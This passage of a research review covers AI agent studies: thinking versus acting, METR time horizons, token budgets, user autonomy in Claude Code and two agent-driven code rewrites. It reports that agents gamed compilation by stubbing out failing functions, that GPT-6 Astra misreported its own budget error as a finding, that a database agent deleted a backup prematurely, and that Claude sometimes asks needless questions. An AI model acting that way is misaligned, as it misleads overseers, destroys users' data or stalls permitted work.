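| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Success fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The airline test has only 50 tasks, which each agent attempted three times, so a gain or loss of eight points could be due to chance. The shop results are more consistent, with four of the five models losing between four and eight points.

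One shop conversation shows what can go wrong when an agent uses the think tool. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the tool, the agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. With the tool, the agent made a private note about the request and asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling, which the customer did without being told of this limit.

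To check whether such omissions cause failures, Li and colleagues went back to failed conversations and found the agent's last message before it first changed the shop's or airline's records. Adding the missing facts to that message corrected the change more often than controls for extra length or for the agent's private thoughts did. A prompt telling agents to share relevant information also reduced the harm from forced thinking. The problem therefore seems to be a fixable failure of communication. It would matter less for an agent that works alone repairing software, since it has nobody to inform before its next step.

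The think tool is also an imperfect substitute for a reasoning model's own thinking. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had no special training in long reasoning. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are already reasoning models, so the tool gave them notes in addition to their own reasoning.

### Choosing tools and moving precisely

A study that turned thinking on and off in the same models also found that it reduced performance. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, gave models a search engine for a catalogue of about 16,000 tools and asked them to list the tools each request needed. They scored the lists by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a list includes wrong tools or omits right ones. Turning thinking on lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B.

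Dai and colleagues used one fixed random seed and reported no error bars, so the two smaller drops may be noise, though the third is less likely to be. They suggest that extra reasoning can lead the search away from the functions the user needs. They also trained two small models to write a reasoning step before each search. The reasoning often just paraphrased the request, and both models had lower F1 than versions trained without it.

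These losses are compatible with the gains for the Qwen3 orchestrator because the tasks differ. The orchestrator had three kinds of help and had to decide how to break up a problem. In the catalogue test, the agent mostly had to match a request to tool descriptions, and each search quickly showed it what was available. For a family diving holiday in Thailand, for example, one search found a tool for dive sites and the next found one for accommodation. Long deliberation before the first search could add little. The test also stopped once the agent had chosen its tools, so it did not measure whether better or worse choices changed the final result for the user.

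Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, found that thinking helped the same models with some tasks and hurt them with others. Their agents saw a simulated home through a camera and moved by giving distances and angles. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did better overall at describing what they saw and at planning household tasks, but they did worse at centring an object in view and at walking to within a metre of it. The planning test let the agents call ready-made navigation commands, so it required little precise movement.

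Peng and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds needless complexity to basic actions. Quick feedback may also explain the difference. An agent that turns too far sees this in the next image and can turn back, so guessing roughly and then correcting may work better than a long calculation from one image. Household plans lack this quick feedback because a badly ordered step may not cause trouble until much later.

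### What overthinking measures

The worry that reasoning models think when they should act became prominent in February 2025 with *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 19 models, now well out of date, on repairing software faults from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking, defined as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have sought or used feedback. A high score could mean that the agent planned at length without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for results, or stopped because it had predicted the outcome instead of checking it.

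Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the overthinking scale and other models 2.2. The paper describes the gap as "nearly three times", but the ratio of these averages is about 1.6. (It also gives two different counts of runs, 4,018 in the abstract and 3,908 in the results.) Each extra point on the scale went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

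This correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures. An agent stuck on a hard fault may start making elaborate plans, or give up, because nothing it has tried has worked. The scoring model was not told whether the final repair succeeded, but its input included the errors along the way.

The same study contains a better test of whether reasoning hurts, with the opposite result. At high reasoning effort, o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks, compared with 21.0% at low effort. Its average overthinking score was also slightly lower at high effort (2.4, compared with 2.8). Overthinking in this sense is therefore different from writing a long chain of thought, and an agent can think briefly and still ignore the output of its tools.

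The harness made a larger difference than the effort setting. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 call tools through OpenAI's built-in format, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. They also found a cheaper alternative to high effort, which cost $1,400 for the whole test. Running o1 twice at low effort, at $400 per run, and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% of the tasks for $800.

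### Thinking against interaction

An agent can also spend extra compute on more actions, as Shen and colleagues proposed in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025). Acting has an advantage when the agent needs a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning.

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave agents only the question from each grade-school mathematics problem and put the facts in a searchable collection of documents. GPT-5 solved 67% of the problems, about 33 percentage points less than when it had all the documents in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%, a drop of about 80 points.

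The best agents searched repeatedly. OpenAI's o3 made 13 tool calls per problem on average and solved 68%, while DeepSeek-V3 made about one. Reasoning models were not always this persistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only three calls per problem and solved 38%. Accuracy also did not closely follow the amount of text written. Claude Sonnet 4 solved slightly more problems than Grok 4 while writing about a sixth as many tokens per call. Zhu and colleagues found that agents were more accurate when they returned more often to topics they had searched earlier. Adding a tool that encouraged agents to do this helped more than making them search for longer.

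These comparisons are between different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. They do show that arithmetic was not the main difficulty, since even GPT-5 found all the relevant documents for only 52% of the problems.

The best balance between thinking and acting also depends on how slow the tools are. If an agent has T seconds, thinks for g seconds per step and waits t seconds for each tool, it can take N steps:

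N = T / (g + t)

Suppose an agent has ten minutes and can think for either 2 or 20 seconds before each action. If its tool responds instantly, it can take 300 steps with the shorter thinking time or 30 with the longer one. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, it can take 11 or 8. Thinking for longer reduces the number of steps by 90% in the first case but only about a quarter in the second.

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between small, fast models and large, slow ones in timed text adventure games. When the game responded at once, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions at one game, *Detective*, within time limits of 50 to 120 seconds. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model was best at all four games. The smallest models did poorly however fast the game responded, because extra turns could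 not make up for weak play. The experiment varied model size rather than the amount of thinking, so it supports the arithmetic only by analogy.

Models do not always make this trade-off well without training. With a limit of three quarters of its usual time on AIME problems, Qwen3-8B finished 30% of them on time. Ma and colleagues trained a version of the model by rewarding correct answers given within a time limit. This version finished 53% on time, and accuracy rose from 27% to 33%.

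Agents can do better with fewer actions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained small models to solve problems using a tool that runs code. The strongest agents reasoned for longer before each call and made fewer calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Weaker agents made frequent, hasty calls that failed more often. This too is a correlation, and better training could have improved both the reasoning and the code. But it fits the orchestrator experiment, in which switching on thinking cut the number of calls and raised accuracy.

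How much another tool call helps depends on what it can supply. In the document-search test, the missing facts existed only in the documents, so an agent that stopped early had to guess. In a mathematics problem, the question already contains all the facts, and running code mainly saves the agent effort or checks its work, so a badly planned call adds little beyond an error message.

### What a thinking switch leaves in place

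Turning off a reasoning model's thinking does not undo its training, so the Qwen3 results show how writing a chain of thought affects a model that has already learned to reason, but not how the model would compare with a version that had no reasoning training. Comparing the two modes could understate the value of that training if some benefits remain when thinking is off, or overstate it if the training made the model depend on thinking and left it unusually weak without it.

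A better comparison gives the same further training to models whose earlier training differed. Yu and colleagues took two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained for long reasoning and one for following instructions, and trained both with reinforcement learning on problems they could solve with a code tool. The reasoning version started with good scores but hardly used the tool, and its calls fell almost to zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call.

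The researchers then tried fine-tuning the reasoning version on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. It began using the tool regularly but only matched the instruction-following version. They attribute this to the model having to unlearn some of its reliance on reasoning alone while it learned to use the tool. The result comes from small models working mainly on mathematics. Yu and colleagues note that long-reasoning models can readily learn to use search engines for questions that need outside knowledge.

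A model also has to learn when tools are worth using. In the same study, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME without tools but only 17.9% in the tool-using set-up. After training with tools, it scored 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its score fell from 35.1% to 23.0% in the tool-using set-up and recovered only to 26.8% after training. Poor results from a new combination of reasoning and tools may therefore reflect a lack of training with tools, although such training does not always reverse the loss.

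Comparing different models can also give a different answer from turning thinking on or off in the same model. In the simulated home, thinking made two models worse at precise movement, yet o3, a reasoning model, was the best of the 15 models at centring an object. It succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. Many other differences between the models could explain that gap, but o3's result shows that reasoning training does not necessarily make an agent clumsy.

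DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer match because they share a base model. Cuadron and colleagues found that the two had similar overthinking scores and performed about equally well on software tasks. They suggest that R1 had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, which would explain why it is much better than V3 at mathematics but little different as an agent.

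## How long a task agents can finish, and at what token budget

Researchers mostly use the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025, to track how much agents can do unaided. Horizons have grown much faster since reasoning models appeared. But an agent's horizon also depends on how many tokens testers let it use, and the measure works best for tasks a program can check.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

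Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
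2. METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Staff then look for reward hacking and check that the model had enough tokens.
3. A statistical program fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

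If h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^b = 1/4. When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches METR's early figures of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same curve, the model would complete a third of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

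A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, using human time as the unit. METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in much less time, and an agent that spends all day on a task that takes a person one hour has not shown a one-day horizon. The length of an agent's uninterrupted turns in a product such as Claude Code is a separate measurement.

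GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of finishing every two-hour task. The human times come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would probably be faster.

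METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original data showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

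| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The estimates become less certain as the horizons grow. The test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. A few weeks later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

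METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 if it doubles every seven months.

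In January, Cotra forecast that agents would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of that range with weeks of the year left.

The November figure, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024, so it does not show a further acceleration. The original doubling time was seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled since then, and most of that change was already visible in January. Some press coverage mistakenly gave the original figure as four months, which makes the pace look almost constant.

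The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error were the same factor for every task, it would scale every model's horizon equally and leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if the error varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

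### What a larger token budget buys

An agent may fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because it runs out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separated these explanations by running the same models at a range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare.

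On AISI's own short hacking exercises, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the exercises only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these needed 50 million. The latest models did better still with more than 100 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on Terminal-Bench were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raising the budget to up to 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%.

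The exception was HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on which every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, AISI found the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token count with the human time. The relationship is a power law:

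tokens = c × t^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures climb faster than the power law allows, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute but gets about a thousand times as many tokens, so they are rough orders of magnitude at best. Results varied a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

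A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that AISI used to test models. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets greatly increased models' 80% time horizons on AISI's hacking exercises. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best current models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

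The horizon grew sevenfold for a twentyfold increase in the budget. If the agents had been limited only by tokens, the power law suggests they could have handled tasks at least 20 times as long. Something else must also limit them on longer tasks, and mistakes that compound from step to step are an obvious candidate.

The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

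Some of these budgets are far beyond ordinary use. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used as many as a billion tokens on the test. It made progress on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, which earlier models could not do.

### Longer tasks, judgement and office work

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark built by taking tasks that agents can do and making them longer. A task's length is the smallest number of actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. For example, finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for less than 200 dollars takes eight actions.

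The designers lengthened some tasks by adding required steps, such as a permission check or another database filter, and others by joining separate tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell steeply with length in all four settings, but the length at which agents broke down differed widely between them. A robot agent that could reliably move one coloured cube might fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents could still handle that many.

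As tasks grew longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions became the main kinds of failure. One database agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, so it could not recover when the transfer failed. A language model classified most of the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' on only 40 runs, though agreement on those was high.

These results are consistent with METR's trend. Every model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. HORIZON describes this decline for one generation of models, while METR tracks how the 50% point moves from one generation to the next. The two also define task length differently. HORIZON makes its web and robot tasks longer by joining separate tasks, so the decline there partly reflects how well agents keep track of several goals. METR would not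 count most of that as a longer task.

A bigger qualification comes from METR's own update, which included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of MIT Technology Review's report on the update, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

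Designing a useful evaluation has no verifiable reward, and an agent cannot test whether its design is any good. The HealthBench plateau suggests that a larger token budget would not help much. METR had earlier found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

Epoch AI has tried handing over its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, every one of those tasks would still have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. When Epoch repeated the test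 in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

One of Astra's mistakes in the October round was to set the token budget for a pilot experiment on other models so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher who made the same error would probably have looked at the empty results and started again.

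Epoch's headline result depends partly on how it chooses tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks models can do will always show them failing. The remaining failures are still informative because they are more common in open-ended work than in coding and data analysis, as METR also found.

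*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR horizons, extrapolated from models' general capability scores, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios mean little because they rest on extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. A gap of this size is also consistent with METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks range over several orders of magnitude. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week.

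### How much of the trend comes from reasoning

The faster pace roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. METR's doubling time for models released since the start of 2024, the year o1 appeared, is less than half the long-run figure. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' computing. Presumably this is because developers can multiply a small expense quickly but can't keep increasing a large one faster than their whole budget. METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

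The change looked more gradual at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original estimate, whereas a great expansion of reinforcement learning might have been expected to produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The post found no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded both reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs.

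Part of the early rise in time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about an hour. Most of that gap falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so the first reasoning models may have looked like a bigger advance than they were.

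METR's change of tasks also affected its estimates. In the January revision, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. These revisions alone made progress look faster.

The harnesses also change. METR chooses a suitable one for each new model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. When METR moved its tests to new software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 performed slightly better on the old software.

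Over the same period, developers trained larger models and gave them far more practice at using tools, which improved DeepSeek's agent even with its reasoning switched off. A comparison between GPT-4o and o3, or between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, reflects all these changes at once. METR's trend is strong evidence that agents can finish much longer tasks unaided, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

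AISI's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because it varies the token budget and keeps the model fixed. It shows that an agent can finish more with more test-time compute. But an agent also uses tokens for tool calls, reading results and repeated attempts, and AISI's figures do not separate these from reasoning. To isolate reasoning, a tester would have to run one model on METR's long tasks at several effort settings, with the same harness and the same total number of tokens. At higher settings, the agent would use more of those tokens for thinking and fewer for actions.

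## How much freedom people give agents in practice

People may still check every step of an agent with a long time horizon, or give it only small jobs. Developers have the best evidence on what people permit, because they can see how customers use their products. Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from its public API, through which other companies run Claude in their own software. The API covers a wider range of work, but Anthropic could study only individual tool calls there, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

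### Long turns are rare

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

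The 99.9th percentile of turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and also notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users alone could lower the percentile. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. If new users double the number of turns and none of their turns is that long, the share drops to one in two thousand, and the 99.9th percentile falls even though existing users work as before.

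Anthropic argues that if capability alone had driven the earlier rise, turn lengths would have jumped with each new model. They rose smoothly across releases, which suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. This is a fair argument against capability as the only cause, but it is weak evidence of how much capability contributed. The published curve is a seven-day average, which blurs sudden jumps. Users also need time to find out what a new model can do, and that gradual discovery would produce much the same curve as growing trust in an old model.

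Later data from outside Anthropic show a less smooth pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a software analytics company's Claude Code records up to late April 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was 94 minutes. It had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, then climbed above 150 during early adoption of Opus 4.7 before settling near 90. A new model can therefore lengthen the longest turns for a while, but these figures don't show a lasting increase. They also don't show that the longest turns doubled after January, because the two studies cover different customers and measure turns differently.

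Agents also don't always work throughout a long turn. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. It also reports that people were involved for 30% or less of the time in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. Much of that difference is due to the length of the turns, since one minute of a user's attention is half of a two-minute turn but 1% of a 100-minute one.

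### From approving to watching

Approval settings show more directly how much freedom people give agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked.

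The comparison may also reflect differences between heavy and lighter users. It covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Both trends would make sense if people stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched.

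On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One possible reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Another is that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

The model also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

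Most of this freedom carried little immediate danger. About 80% of API tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test work before using it. People may be slower to give agents the same freedom in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

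### People choose the task, agents choose the method

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined which decisions people left to the agent in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the discount example, the user decides that the price is wrong and needs fixing, and the agent decides which line to change.

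Claude took about ten actions per user prompt on average. This fell to about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

Users who knew the subject well got more work from each prompt. Claude rated their expertise on a five-point scale, using signs such as how precisely they gave directions. Prompts from novices typically led to five actions and those from experts to 12, or 140% more. Much of that gap reflects what experts use the tool for. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

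People therefore get different amounts of independent work from similar models. Some of the remaining difference may come from precise instructions that contain more work, rather than from extra freedom. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program or schedule starts the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes many of the agents that people supervise least.

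### Can agents handle more freedom than they get?

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledges that a time horizon and a turn length are not directly comparable. The five-hour figure is also a 50% horizon, meaning the model is expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length, and a user who wants to leave an agent alone would prefer better odds. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it covers tasks that take a person about 75 minutes. An agent working three times as fast would finish one in 25 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code may already have been close to what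 the model could do reliably. The 45-second median is also weak evidence of an overhang, because many requests need only a little work.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom did not prevent better results. But Anthropic's models and product also improved during those months, so staff may have intervened less only because the agent had become more capable. A better test would give some users' agents more freedom while keeping the model the same.

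### What people did in two large rewrites

Two software projects from 2026 show how much work people can hand to agents when they organise a project around them. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, contained about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The agents finished the move in 11 days, but Sumner also had a lot to do.

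1. He decided to translate the whole program at once and keep its structure, so that his team would still understand the code.
2. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and Sumner read it through.
3. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
4. He set up loops in which one agent wrote code, at least two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.
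5. He watched the output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.
6. When all the tests passed, he checked that they had really run, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

Sumner's monitoring and corrections both mattered. Two minutes into the main translation, agents began running commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

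In the busiest hour, the agents recorded 695 sets of changes, far too many for one person to approve one by one. Sumner relied mainly on the reviewing agents and a test suite that made over a million checks, though he also compared much of the old and new code himself. Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. One was a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

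Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Much of that sophistication was in the process around the model, so the project is weak evidence that an ordinary user could leave the same model to work alone for 11 days.

GitHub more gradually rewrote its Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agents, from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, says the rewrite was not affordable before agents (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*).

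| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| How the code went in | One merge at the end | 128 pull requests |
| Lead engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

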